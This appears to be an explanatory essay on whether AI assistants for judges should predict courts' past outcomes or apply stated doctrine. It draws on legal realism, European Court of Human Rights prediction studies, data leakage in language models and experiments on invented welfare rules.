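# Should AI systems assisting judges mirror precedent or reason from principle?

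## Two ways an AI assistant can advise a judge

An AI assistant for judges takes in the papers of a case and suggests how to decide it, or a question within it. Its builders must choose whether to aim for what courts have done in similar cases or for the answer that follows from the statutes, treaties and leading cases that courts recognise as law. The two aims often lead to the same advice, but they diverge wherever judges' practice departs from the law as judges state it. Lawyers were arguing over how the two relate long before computers, but the choice is now a practical one because surveys suggest that most US federal judges use AI tools in some capacity, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), a report on a lecture by the law professor Eric Posner.

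### An application to appeal late

Suppose a court accepts appeals for thirty days after a judgment. Its rules allow a judge to admit a late appeal after weighing the length of the delay, the reason for it, and the harm it has done to the other side. An applicant without a lawyer files twelve days late and attaches a hospital certificate that covers most of the period. The other side can't point to any harm it has suffered.

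The court has kept its last 1,000 decisions on applications of this kind. Nothing in the provision concerns lawyers, but judges excused 340 of the 500 applicants who had lawyers (68 percent) and 160 of the 500 who did not (32 percent).

A mirroring assistant gives the answer that courts have given in similar cases, weighing each factor as their decisions show they have weighed it. Engineers usually build one through outcome prediction, which means training a model on past cases until it can predict the court's result from a description of the case. A model trained on these 1,000 decisions will probably learn that applicants with lawyers tend to succeed. It will then count the lack of a lawyer against the applicant from the hospital, and may well advise the judge to refuse.

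A doctrine-applying assistant gives the answer that follows from the law as stated in statutes, treaties and binding cases. It applies the three factors and advises the judge to admit the appeal, because twelve days is a fairly short delay, a stay in hospital is a good reason, and nobody has come to harm. The missing lawyer is a legally irrelevant factor, meaning a feature of the case that should not affect the result under the law as courts state it.

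The totals alone cannot show whether the gap between 68 and 32 percent reflects bias. Lawyers know that a judge will want proof of the reason for a delay, so they attach it. The two archives below have identical totals and are sorted by whether the applicant attached documents.

| Applications | First archive: excused | Second archive: excused |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, documents attached | 320 of 400 (80%) | 225 of 250 (90%) |
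| Lawyer, no documents | 20 of 100 (20%) | 115 of 250 (46%) |
| No lawyer, documents attached | 80 of 100 (80%) | 100 of 250 (40%) |
| No lawyer, no documents | 80 of 400 (20%) | 60 of 250 (24%) |
| All with lawyers | 340 of 500 (68%) | 340 of 500 (68%) |
| All without lawyers | 160 of 500 (32%) | 160 of 500 (32%) |

In the first archive, the lawyer makes no difference once the documents are accounted for. Judges excused 80 percent of documented applications and 20 percent of the others, with or without a lawyer. Since a proven reason is a better reason, they were applying the provision as written. A mirroring assistant whose data included the lawyer but not the documents would put the hospital applicant's chances at 32 percent. Judges excused 80 percent of such applicants, so the assistant would fail to mirror what they did. If its data also included the documents, it would give the same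 advice as the doctrine-applying assistant.

More data of that kind does not help in the second archive, where documented applications succeeded 90 percent of the time with a lawyer and 40 percent without one. In that archive, the hospital applicant's case is a divergence case, meaning that stated doctrine and courts' actual practice lead to different results. Even these figures don't prove bias, because lawyers may turn away clients with hopeless applications or explain a good reason more fully than a certificate does.

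### The law as courts state it

To apply the law, an assistant needs it in some definite form, and the law comes in several forms. A statute is a written law that a legislature has enacted. A precedent is an earlier court decision that a later court must or may follow. Doctrine is a broader term for all the rules, tests and principles that courts say govern a question, whether they come from statutes, treaties or cases.

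Most decisions never become precedents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that most cases turn on who did what to whom, while the parties agree about the law. A precedent comes from a case in which the parties disagreed about the law and the court had to settle it. The holding, or *ratio decidendi*, is the proposition of law for which the case is authority, and it binds later courts. Other remarks in the judgment, the *obiter dicta*, are not binding.

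Courts seldom state their holdings explicitly, so later readers have to construct them. The encyclopedia's example is a person who fell ill after drinking from an opaque bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable although the two had no contract. That holding might cover only drinks, or anything people consume, or any article for human use that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Late appeals would raise the same difficulty. If a higher court excused a delay because the applicant had needed an emergency operation, its holding might cover only operations, illness in general, or every event outside the applicant's control.

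A later court may also distinguish the precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. The encyclopedia gives two formal limits on this. The court's new, narrower ruling must keep all the factors in the earlier holding, and it must still support the earlier result.

Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. The thirty-day limit is a rule in this narrower sense, because anyone who knows the two dates knows whether the appeal is late. The three-factor test is a standard, because the judge must consider certain factors but decide how much weight to give each. Antonin Scalia, the US Supreme Court justice, distrusted such standards. In his essay "The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules", quoted in the Federalist Society's *the rule of law as a law of rules*, he wrote that an appellate judge who balances all the factors "begins to resemble a finder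 of fact more than a determiner of law". He wanted judges to announce firm rules, which would bind them in the next case, when they might prefer the opposite result. Another extract, in the Berkman Klein Center's *legal theory*, adds that critics can hardly show two decisions to be inconsistent when each rests on the totality of the circumstances. Blocher recounts in *Roberts' Rules* that John Roberts, while still a lawyer in private practice, told the Supreme Court that the results of balancing tests depend on who does the balancing.

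The three-factor test tells a doctrine-applying assistant which factors to consider but not how much weight to give each one. If the delay were ninety days, the reason excellent and the harm moderate, the text of the provision would not settle the matter. The assistant would have to look for an answer in the leading cases or report that the law leaves the decision to the judge. A mirroring assistant can estimate the missing weights from the archive. In the second archive, though, its estimate would include a weight for having a lawyer, and its training would not distinguish that weight from the others.

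### Formalism and realism

Legal formalism is the view that judges decide, or should decide, by applying legal rules to facts. A person can believe that judges should work this way while doubting that they do. The formalist later writers cite most is Christopher Columbus Langdell, who taught at Harvard in the late nineteenth century. Langdell wrote in the preface to a casebook for students that law "considered as a science, consists of certain principles or doctrines" (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Law School Casebook*).

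Law teachers of that period compared a well-organised body of law to geometry. The Berkman Klein Center's *Legal Realism and the Realist Critique* describes how they studied courts' responses to a type of problem, drew a few axioms from them, and deduced specific rules from the axioms. They urged courts to repudiate decisions that conflicted with the resulting system. Outcome prediction has no equivalent step, so a wrong decision counts as much as a right one in the training data unless someone removes it.

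Legal realism is the view that judges respond mainly to the facts and to considerations outside the stated rules. The American realists wrote mostly in the 1920s and 1930s, but they took much from *The Path of the Law* (1897), a lecture by Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts. Holmes told law students that the object of their study was prediction. People pay lawyers because courts can turn the power of the state against them, and they want to know when that will happen. He asked the students to take the position of a bad man, who cares nothing for ethics but wants to stay out of prison. Such a man wants to know what the courts are likely to do and has no interest in axioms or deductions. Holmes defined law the same way, as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious".

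The lecture gives the example of a lawyer who, in writing up a contract case, leaves out that the client wore a white hat when making the contract, because the court will act the same way whatever the client wore. By this test, a fact is relevant only if it helps predict what the court will do. For the late appeal, this makes the applicant's lawyer relevant in the second archive, because anyone forecasting the result would have to take the lawyer into account, even though the provision doesn't mention one.

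Holmes also gave a real example of such divergence. Judges of the time instructed juries that an employer was liable for a worker's injury only if the employer had been negligent, but juries generally found for the worker when a case reached them. Holmes traced this to a half-conscious battle over policy. The traditional law confined liability to harm that a prudent person might have foreseen, while much of the community wanted certain people to insure the safety of those they dealt with. Holmes thought logic could not decide between the two because "You can give any conclusion a logical form" and the choice really depends on a judgment about competing social aims.

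In the same lecture, Holmes argued against imitation. He called it revolting to have no better reason for a rule than that it dates from the time of Henry IV, and worse if the original grounds have vanished and the rule survives by "blind imitation of the past". He wanted lawyers to state the purpose of every rule and ask whether the rule served it. Prediction was the right method for someone advising a client, but that did not make repetition a good reason for a judge's decision.

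Karl Llewellyn, a leading legal realist, shifted attention from forecasts to what officials do. The best-known passage of his book *The Bramble Bush* (1930), which circulates online as *What Law Business is About* (2007), describes law as the business of dealing with disputes. Llewellyn wrote that what judges, sheriffs, clerks and jailers do about disputes "is, to my mind, the law itself". He added that they act regularly enough for people to predict what they will do tomorrow, though in many cases not with certainty.

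Twenty years later, Llewellyn (1950), in *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons*, gave a fuller account of how facts influence decisions. Judges form a sense of what result would be sensible in the situation before them, and this guides how they read the authorities. Llewellyn estimated that in about six appeals out of ten, this sense is so clear that the earlier cases seem to support it readily. Llewellyn distinguished a judge's response to the type of situation, such as late filing through illness, from the response to the particular quarrel between the parties. A judge who thinks about the type tends to produce a simple rule that others can use, while one who responds to the quarrel can easily confuse sympathy for one party with justice. Past outcomes contain both kinds of response, so an assistant that mirrors them learns from both.

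*Rethinking Legal Realism* (Leiter, 1997) argues that the realists all thought judges respond primarily to the facts of the case, and that almost none of them said rules never matter. Leiter quotes judges and scholars who attribute a stronger view to the realists, that judges choose the result they personally like and then justify it in legal language, but he thinks this describes Jerome Frank better than the others. He argues that most realists wanted to predict decisions, which is possible only if something constrains the judge. No outsider could foresee a decision that depended on one judge's private history. The realists thought the constraints were largely social, such as a judge's earlier career in commercial practice and familiarity with what traders regard as fair. A mirroring assistant also depends on judges being constrained, since it can learn only those influences on them that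 recur from case to case.

In arguing against formalism, the realists also claimed that in most disputes that reach a court, the legitimate legal reasons do not single out one result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy* reports that, on Leiter's reading, some realists therefore concluded that scholars should stop asking which decision the law justifies and instead study which facts and reasons produce which decisions. One reply is that a theory can still be useful if it tells a judge that two outcomes are defensible and a third is not. Defenders of the realist programme answer that this gives little guidance to a judge who still has to pick one of the two. In the experiments that Posner described in the 2026 lecture, language models behaved like formalists.

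### Precedent as a norm and past outcomes as a pattern

"Mirroring precedent" can mean following binding cases or matching the pattern of past outcomes. An assistant that applies doctrine also follows binding cases, because doing so is part of doctrine. It would be failing at its task if it ignored a higher court's ruling on late appeals. The two designs differ in whether they rely on precedent as a norm, which places a duty on later courts, or on past outcomes as a pattern in what courts have tended to do.

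The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the duty to follow precedent by distinguishing two kinds of authority. An earlier decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which it was made give good reason to think it correct. A judge can use it as evidence and set it aside if better evidence turns up. A precedent has practical authority, which means that it helps make the law what it is, and a lower court must follow or distinguish it even if the court is sure it was wrong. Some legal systems officially give earlier cases only theoretical authority. Courts there hear arguments from past cases but must justify their decisions from legislation or other legal materials. Past outcomes are closer to mere evidence in such a system, though the value of each still depends on who decided it and how thoroughly.

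The two assistants would react differently to a new ruling. Suppose the highest court rules that judges must not hold the lack of a lawyer against a late applicant. That one decision changes the law for every court below, so a doctrine-applying assistant should change its advice as soon as it has the ruling. A mirroring assistant still has 1,000 older decisions in its training data, and its advice will shift only when its engineers retrain it on enough new decisions, or reweight or discard the old ones. A doctrine-applying assistant also shouldn't treat those 1,000 decisions as binding just because they are numerous and uniform, since they bind nobody if none of them settled a disputed point of law.

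Eliot (2020), in *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning*, quotes a fanciful example that makes the same point. A lawyer's investigators find that a judge favours the plaintiff 84 percent of the time after breakfast at McDonald's, and the defendant 90 percent of the time after breakfast at Dunkin' Donuts. The lawyer tells the court that the judge ate at McDonald's that morning and must therefore find for the plaintiff. The pattern may predict the ruling very well, but it is absurd as a legal argument, because what the judge has tended to do after a given breakfast is no reason to do it again.

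The philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a related objection to the prediction theory. If "the law" just means a prediction of what the court will do, a judge trying to find out the law is trying to predict her own decision. Leiter accepts that this defeats the theory as an account of what the word "law" means, but replies that the realists were explaining decisions, not defining the word. The objection is also somewhat weaker against a mirroring assistant, which can tell a judge what her colleagues have done. But Hart also argued, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, that the rule by which officials recognise something as law requires them to hold certain attitudes towards it as well as behave regularly. Judges in the second archive regularly favour applicants with lawyers, but none of them would cite having a lawyer as a ground for a decision, or criticise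 a colleague for not favouring those applicants.

The line between norm and pattern blurs in hard cases. In the opinions that one good state court issued on a single day, Llewellyn counted 26 ways of handling the court's own earlier cases, and he considered all of them correct. A court can apply a settled rule to wholly new circumstances, for example, or decline to because nobody has extended it that far. Llewellyn concluded that a disputed point may have two, three or ten correct answers, and that the court always has to choose among them. A doctrine-applying assistant must therefore choose too, or give the judge all the correct answers. If it chooses whichever reading courts usually prefer, it has started to mirror them.

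### The European Court of Human Rights

Much of the research on predicting outcomes concerns the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) explains that states can bring cases against each other, but nearly all applicants are individuals, who must first have used every effective remedy in their own country's courts. The Convention covered 47 states when the paper was published and has covered 46 since Russia left in 2022. Three of its articles recur in prediction studies: Article 3 prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, Article 6 protects the right to a fair trial, and Article 8 protects private and family life, home and correspondence. The applicant who filed late from the hospital,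 if refused at every level at home, could complain under Article 6 of having lost access to a court.

An application must be ruled admissible before the Court considers its merits. The criteria are largely procedural, and most applications fail. In 2015 single judges declared inadmissible or struck out some 78,700 applications, three-judge committees about 4,100 and the larger chambers 900. The Court gave 891 judgments on the merits that year. It does not report the cases it rejects at this stage as it reports judgments, so the researchers could not include them in a study of case texts.

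On the merits, the Court decides for each article it examines whether there was a violation or no violation. It often leaves some complaints undecided because they overlap with one it has already settled. The judgment that follows has a fixed order:

- The procedure section records the steps before the Court, from the application to the judgment.
- The facts section recounts the circumstances of the case, including what happened in the national courts. It also sets out the relevant law apart from the Convention itself, mostly national law along with some international material.
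- The law section takes the alleged violations in turn. It summarises the arguments of the applicant and the state and then gives the Court's own reasoning, which usually starts from principles in its earlier case law.
- The operative provisions announce the outcome, violation or no violation, sometimes with an order on costs.

The Court drafts all four parts itself, including the facts. It takes the facts mostly from the national courts' account, but it also decides which events to recount.

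## Predicting the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights

The fixed order of these judgments makes them convenient for outcome prediction. A program can remove the operative provisions and use the remaining text to infer whether the Court found a violation. Aletras and colleagues did this in the first systematic study of its kind on the Court. Their best models matched the Court's decisions in 79 percent of cases on average, and they thought the results gave some support to legal realism. Later researchers have disputed the realist reading and asked whether a program that uses part of a finished judgment is predicting anything.

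### How the predictor works

The researchers collected English-language judgments on Articles 3, 6 and 8 from HUDOC, the Court's public database. They labelled a case +1 if the Court had found a violation of the article and −1 if it had not. For each article they kept every case with the rarer outcome and drew an equal number at random from the rest. This left 250 cases on Article 3, 80 on Article 6 and 254 on Article 8. In this balanced set of 584 cases, random guessing would be right about half the time.

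A classifier works on numbers, so the researchers next converted each text into a list of them. After deleting very common words such as "the", they found the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words, known as n-grams, in the cases for each article. They then recorded the relative frequency of every n-gram in each section of each judgment. The list can show that a text mentions "national security" often, but not who threatened it or how the Court assessed the claim.

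The researchers also used topics to describe the cases more briefly. A clustering algorithm sorted the n-grams into 30 topics by grouping those that tend to appear in the same cases. The researchers labelled the most predictive topics by hand, for example as "Enforcement of domestic judgments and reasonable time".

The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

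score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the features of a case, w₁ to wₙ are their weights, and b is a constant. The machine predicts a violation if the score is above zero and no violation if below. It is trained to find weights that put violation cases above zero and the others below, with as wide a margin between them as possible. A setting called C determines how heavily it penalises training cases inside the margin or on the wrong side.

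Suppose a model for Article 6 had only two features, the frequency of "enforcement" with a weight of 4 and the frequency of "property" with a weight of −3, and a constant of −0.1. A text with frequencies of 0.10 and 0.05 would score 0.40 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.15, which is positive, so the model would predict a violation. The weights come entirely from past outcomes, without any input about what Article 6 requires.

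The researchers tested the models with tenfold cross-validation. They divided each article's cases into ten parts with equal numbers of both outcomes, trained on nine parts, and tested on the tenth. They repeated this until they had tested on every part once. For Article 3, they trained on 225 cases and tested on 25 in each round. Accuracy is the share of cases predicted correctly.

| Text or features used | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
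|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances of the case | 68% | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Topics | 78% | 81% | 76% | 78% |
| Circumstances and topics together | 75% | 84% | 78% | 79% |

On average, the circumstances predicted outcomes better than any other part of the judgment. Adding the rest of the judgment helped only slightly on Article 3, where the full text reached 70 percent accuracy, and not at all on the other two articles. The law section did worst, averaging 62 percent.

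### The inference to legal realism

Aletras and colleagues used the circumstances as a stand-in for the non-legal facts of a case, and the law section as a stand-in for legal reasons and arguments. Because the circumstances predicted outcomes better, they inferred that judges in hard cases respond mainly to facts, as the realists held. They acknowledged that both stand-ins were crude and that a sophisticated formalist could interpret the results differently.

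Even an unsophisticated formalist would expect facts to predict outcomes. A judge who applied the three-factor test for late appeals as written would base every decision on facts, such as the length of the delay. In *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, Pasquale and Cashwell (2018) call the finding that facts affect decisions trivial, because proceedings in which facts had no effect would be lawless. Evidence for realism would have to show that judges respond to legally irrelevant facts.

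The most predictive topics mostly do not show this. One concerned long prison sentences, which usually do not violate Article 3. Another concerned social policy, where the Court gives governments wide discretion under Article 8, and a third concerned authorities' failure to enforce national judgments, which often violates Article 6. Aletras and colleagues observed that these topics match well-established trends in the Court's case law. A formalist would expect the same trends, though the match does not show that the model used legal reasons.

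The law section's low score is also weak evidence, because most of the cases had no such section. It was missing from 162 of the 250 cases on Article 3, 52 of the 80 on Article 6, and 146 of the 254 on Article 8. Aletras and colleagues named this as an important reason for the low score, and explained that the section is absent when the Court finds a case inadmissible, which they counted as no violation. But inadmissibility cannot explain every missing section, because only 125 of the Article 3 cases ended in no violation, so at least 37 of the 162 cases without a law section must have ended in a violation. The Court gives legal reasons when it finds a violation, so the software that split up the judgments may have missed some law sections.

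A classifier with no text to read can only guess. If the missing law sections were spread evenly over the two outcomes, the classifier would be right about half the time on the cases without one, which make up roughly 62 percent of the total. To reach 62 percent accuracy overall, it would have to be right on a little over 80 percent of the rest. On that assumption, the law sections that did exist predicted outcomes better than the circumstances did. This would not vindicate formalism, because the law section contains the Court's own reasoning and sometimes reveals the result. The comparison can't measure how much legal reasons matter.

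The circumstances have a different weakness. The Court drafts them, and whoever writes them may already know the outcome when choosing which events to include. Aletras and colleagues accepted that the wording might be "tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome", but argued that the problem is limited because the Court mostly relies on the national courts' accounts, it cannot openly show bias, and the parties seldom dispute the facts as the judgment presents them.

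Pasquale and Cashwell objected that almost any judge writing to justify a decision knows which version of the facts will support it, and can highlight helpful facts and leave out unhelpful ones. A court that must appear neutral has even more reason to hide such choices. If they are right, part of what the classifier found in the circumstances was the Court's legal view of the case, so the contrast between facts and law does not hold.

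Admissibility screening also favours the realist reading. When an application fails the largely procedural criteria, as most do, the law settles the outcome however compelling the facts are. Pasquale and Cashwell objected that the study therefore left out the cases in which law decides everything. Aletras and colleagues had themselves raised a similar worry, that cases which survive both the national courts and the screening may be ones in which the legal reasons support both sides, so the facts have to decide the outcome. Similarly, someone who studied only late appeals would never see a judge accept an appeal because it met the thirty-day limit, and might conclude that judges care about hospital certificates and not about rules.

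Pasquale and Cashwell also suspected that chance explained some of the accuracy. With enough features, some will match the outcomes by coincidence, just as the divorce rate in Maine once closely tracked margarine consumption. They noted that the most predictive topic for Article 8 included the words "son", "body", "result" and "russian". Cross-validation reduces this risk, because a coincidence in nine tenths of the cases will seldom recur in the remaining tenth. But it does not protect against a legally irrelevant correlation that runs through the whole archive. If the Court has found many violations in Russian cases, the word "Russian" will help to predict violations in the held-out cases too, although an applicant's nationality is not a reason to find one.

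### Classification and forecasting

Pasquale and Cashwell compared the study to "predicting" what a judge had for breakfast by analysing the food on the judge's plate. The classifier used text that did not exist until the Court released the judgment. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues proposed separate names for two tasks that researchers had been calling prediction. Classification uses text written after the decision, while forecasting uses only text that existed before it.

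Testing on later cases is not enough to turn classification into forecasting. Three of the same researchers had already run such a test with text from finished judgments. They left out the law section, because it often reveals the outcome, and trained a linear support vector machine for each of nine articles. When the training and test cases came from the same mix of years, average accuracy was 75 percent. They could not reproduce the 79 percent that Aletras and colleagues had reported, partly because the application numbers of the original cases were unavailable. When they used the same methods, they got lower scores with both the same amount of data and more data.

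Models for Articles 3, 6 and 8 that were trained on judgments up to 2013, or in one version up to 2005, averaged between 58 and 68 percent accuracy on judgments from 2014 to 2017, compared with 77 percent when the years were mixed. For the version ending in 2013, having less training data explains little of the drop, since a mixed-year set of the same size gave almost the same accuracy as the full one. The version ending in 2005 had far fewer cases to learn from, so its result reflects both the smaller set and the gap in time. An assistant that mirrors precedent would always face such a gap, because the case before the judge is newer than anything in its training data.

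The same researchers also gave a classifier only the surnames of the judges who sat in each case, and it was right 65 percent of the time on average. The judge from the accused state always sits in a chamber case, and judges serve limited terms, so the surnames also reveal which state the applicant was complaining about and roughly when the Court decided the case. The result therefore does not prove that the outcome depends on who is judging. A mirroring assistant could use the surnames to improve its predictions whatever the explanation, but legal doctrine gives them no weight.

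To forecast a judgment, researchers need documents from before it, and this Court publishes some. When the Court wants a government to respond to an application, it sends the government questions and a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them. In one Hungarian case, it asked whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment. These documents, known as communicated cases, often appear years before the judgment, but the Court produces them for only about 15 to 20 percent of applications.

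*JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues) describes a website that uses communicated cases to predict pending judgments and then shows the predictions beside the actual decisions. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) gives the system's accuracy as 75 percent. This matches the earlier figure for nine articles, but that figure came from finished judgments rather than communicated cases. The 2021 paper gives a lower accuracy for the website, around 70 percent.

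To compare the two tasks, Medvedeva and colleagues used the same cases for both. They tried a support vector machine and two variants of BERT, a neural network that learns general patterns of language from a large body of text before it is trained on a particular task. One variant, H-BERT, processes each fact in a long document separately and then combines the results. One version of each model used the facts section of the final judgment, and the other used the communicated case. Both versions classified cases by whether the Court found a violation of at least one article.

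They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. For the answer "violation", precision is the share of the model's "violation" answers that were correct, and recall is the share of actual violations that it identified. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. When H-BERT forecast the judgments of 2019, its precision for violations was 0.72 and its recall 0.63, for an F1 of 0.67. Its F1 for "no violation" was 0.61, so the average of the two, the macro F1, was 0.64. H-BERT had scored 0.92 on the facts sections of the same judgments.

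| Model and text (macro F1) | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, final judgment | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| H-BERT, final judgment | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Support vector machine, communicated case | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| H-BERT, communicated case | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.64 is larger than in most years. H-BERT lost 16 to 18 points in each of the three years before, and in 2020 it did slightly better on communicated cases than on final judgments. The researchers looked for unusual features in the 2020 cases, such as length, vocabulary or mix of states, but found no explanation. In the other four years, H-BERT clearly beat the support vector machine on final judgments but had little or no advantage on communicated cases. Its advantage therefore came mostly from using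 something that only the final text contained.

Outcomes may be easier to predict from the facts sections of final judgments because the Court worded them with the outcome in mind. Medvedeva and colleagues favoured this explanation after they shortened those sections to the length of the communicated cases and found that the support vector machine still did about as well. But the final facts also include the government's side and whatever the Court learned from it, while a communicated case contains only the applicant's account, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of biased wording from that of better information. A judge using an assistant before the decision would have both sides' papers but no finished account of the facts, so we can't tell from either score exactly how well the assistant would do.

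Classification remained the norm. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023 that claimed to predict court decisions, and found that only 12 used information available before the judgment. Three more may have, but their data was private. Some of the other papers reported accuracy above 90 percent, including one that reached 98 percent on this Court, while the 12 reported performance between 56 and 79 percent. Those 12 covered nine courts, so the timing of the documents cannot explain all of the difference. The communicated cases give more direct evidence because the court and the cases stay the same.

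Balanced test sets create another difficulty, since the Court finds violations much more often than not. O'Sullivan and Beel (2019), in *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions*, trained classifiers for 12 articles on balanced sets but tested them on cases in realistic proportions. The classifiers were right 68.83 percent of the time. Always predicting the outcome that had been more common for the article in the past was right 86.68 percent of the time, but this method gives a judge no information about the case at hand. For Article 6, where 91 percent of past judgments had found a violation, it predicted a violation in every case. Most of the classifiers' errors were missed violations, as one would expect after training on equal numbers of both outcomes.

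### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Progress was uneven even on classification, the easier task. *The Judge Variable* (2025) reports that accuracy fell when researchers applied methods like those used in 2016 to larger data sets, rose to 82 percent with neural networks trained on about 11,000 cases, and was lower again in later work on 20,000 cases.

Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, trained Longformer, a language model for long documents, on Article 6 judgments from before 2015 and tested it on later ones. They measured its accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, scaled so that perfect predictions score 100 and guessing scores about zero. With the usual labelling method, which treats the rulings of the Court's seven-judge chambers as correct, the model scored 14 on later chamber cases and −5 on cases before the Grand Chamber, the 17-judge body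 whose judgments are final. No other labelling method scored above 16 on the chamber cases or 23 on the Grand Chamber cases, of which there were only 34.

These scores are low even though the model used facts sections from finished judgments. One likely reason is that the mix of outcomes had changed. The Court found a violation in 87 percent of chamber cases in the earlier period and 70 percent in the later one. The model was also trained on small balanced sets of at most 1,376 original cases, and could not process the longest texts in full.

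General-purpose language models need no training on the Court's cases, because a user can describe a case and ask for the outcome. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on recent cases about freedom of expression, which Article 10 protects. They gave it the facts and relevant national law from each judgment, and a list of the earlier cases the Court had cited. In one version, the model received only basic instructions. In another, it also received an expert's description of the steps the Court follows, and in a third, it worked out the steps from the Court's official guide to the article.

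The main results cover 22 cases, and the Court had found a violation in 17 of them. Always answering "violation" would therefore be right 77 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 also scored 77 percent with the expert's steps and with the guide. With only basic instructions it scored 82 percent, which is one more case correct. This small sample gives no sign that the model could tell violations from non-violations, even with the Court's own account of the facts. It is also weak evidence about other articles or stronger models, such as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released before the project ended.

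Predictions about the US Supreme Court have a similar problem. According to beSpacific's *Predicting the Court*, a summary of research on language models as forecasters, much of the models' accuracy on individual justices' votes reflected the usual ideological alignments rather than analysis of the case.

Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, obtained more encouraging results on freedom of assembly, which Article 11 protects. They asked seven language models to predict the Court's decision and its reasons from a sketch of the case taken from the Court's website. The baseline condition supplied only this sketch, and another added an explanation of the four stages of Article 11 analysis, from whether the article applies to what follows from a breach. Four further conditions added material that software had retrieved from the Court's guide to the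 article, a structured map of its doctrine, or both. The retrieved material brought the models' predicted outcomes and reasons substantially closer to the Court's.

Engel and colleagues reasoned that if judges use doctrine only to justify decisions they have reached on other grounds, giving a model the doctrine should barely improve its predictions. The improvement therefore counts against the strongest realist view. It is not decisive, because the Court's guide describes the outcomes of past cases as well as the rules they state. A model could use the guide to find similar cases and copy their results, as an assistant that mirrors precedent would.

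Language models also raise a problem that the support vector machines of 2016 did not have. They learn from vast amounts of text, which may include the judgment they are supposed to predict. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) gives an example from another court. A model correctly put the probability of a ruling at zero, but all five claims it offered in support described the court's actual decision, so it was recalling the outcome rather than forecasting it. When the researchers restricted it to information from before the ruling, its estimate rose to 15 percent, which was still a good forecast.

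Raina and colleagues chose judgments published from April 2025 onwards to limit the risk that models had been trained on them, but GPT-5.4's training data runs to the end of August 2025, so it could include about half of them. Engel and colleagues based their main analysis on two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, whose training data ended before the Court decided any of the 13 test cases. Very few judgments are recent enough to test the newest models this way. Medvedeva and McBride recommend collecting the documents in pending cases, recording the predictions, and waiting for the Court to decide.

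## Whether outcome-trained models learn legal reasons

A model can match a court's outcomes by using the reasons the law recognises or anything else that correlates with those outcomes. An output's rationale is the set of reasons or conditions it depends on. A judge has to care about the rationale of an assistant's advice, because a model that is usually right for the wrong reasons will fail in cases where those reasons and the legal ones lead to different outcomes.

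It is hard to check whether a model has learned legal reasons using real judgments, because nobody knows everything that influenced the judges. Some researchers have therefore used invented cases and written the rule that decides them.

### An invented benefit with a known rule

In 1993 the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon made up a welfare benefit that pays pensioners the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant must meet six conditions:

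- The applicant has reached pension age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
- The applicant has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
- The applicant is married to the patient.
- The applicant is not absent from the UK.
- The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
- The applicant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

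Bench-Capon generated applicants by computer and described each one with 64 features, of which 12 were relevant to the eligibility conditions and 52 were noise. Small neural networks then learned from 2,400 applicants labelled eligible or ineligible, without being given the rule. They classified 99 percent of new applicants correctly but had not learned the conditions on age and distance.

Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the experiment with modern software in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021) and found the same pattern. The pattern arises because Bench-Capon designed each ineligible applicant to fail one condition but filled in the remaining features at random, so that on average they failed about four. Someone who is too young for the benefit will probably also be too rich, or not married to the patient. A network could therefore check only four of the six conditions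 and still classify 98.95 percent of applicants correctly.

Bench-Capon therefore made a second kind of data, in which every ineligible applicant fails exactly one condition. Steging and colleagues trained networks on both kinds, with 2,400 and then 50,000 applicants. They also built two tests, one in which applicants could fail only the age condition and one in which they could fail only the distance condition.

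| Training data | Accuracy, several failures | Accuracy, one failure | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 applicants, several failures | 99% | 72% | 52% | 50% |
| 2,400 applicants, one failure | 96% | 91% | 86% | 86% |
| 50,000 applicants, several failures | 99.8% | 82% | 63% | 65% |
| 50,000 applicants, one failure | 99.6% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

A network that approved everybody would score 50 percent on the distance test, so the networks in the first row had learned nothing useful about distance. They also made mistakes on other conditions. They got 72 percent of the one-failure applicants right, while a network that ignored age and distance but applied the other four conditions perfectly would get 83 percent.

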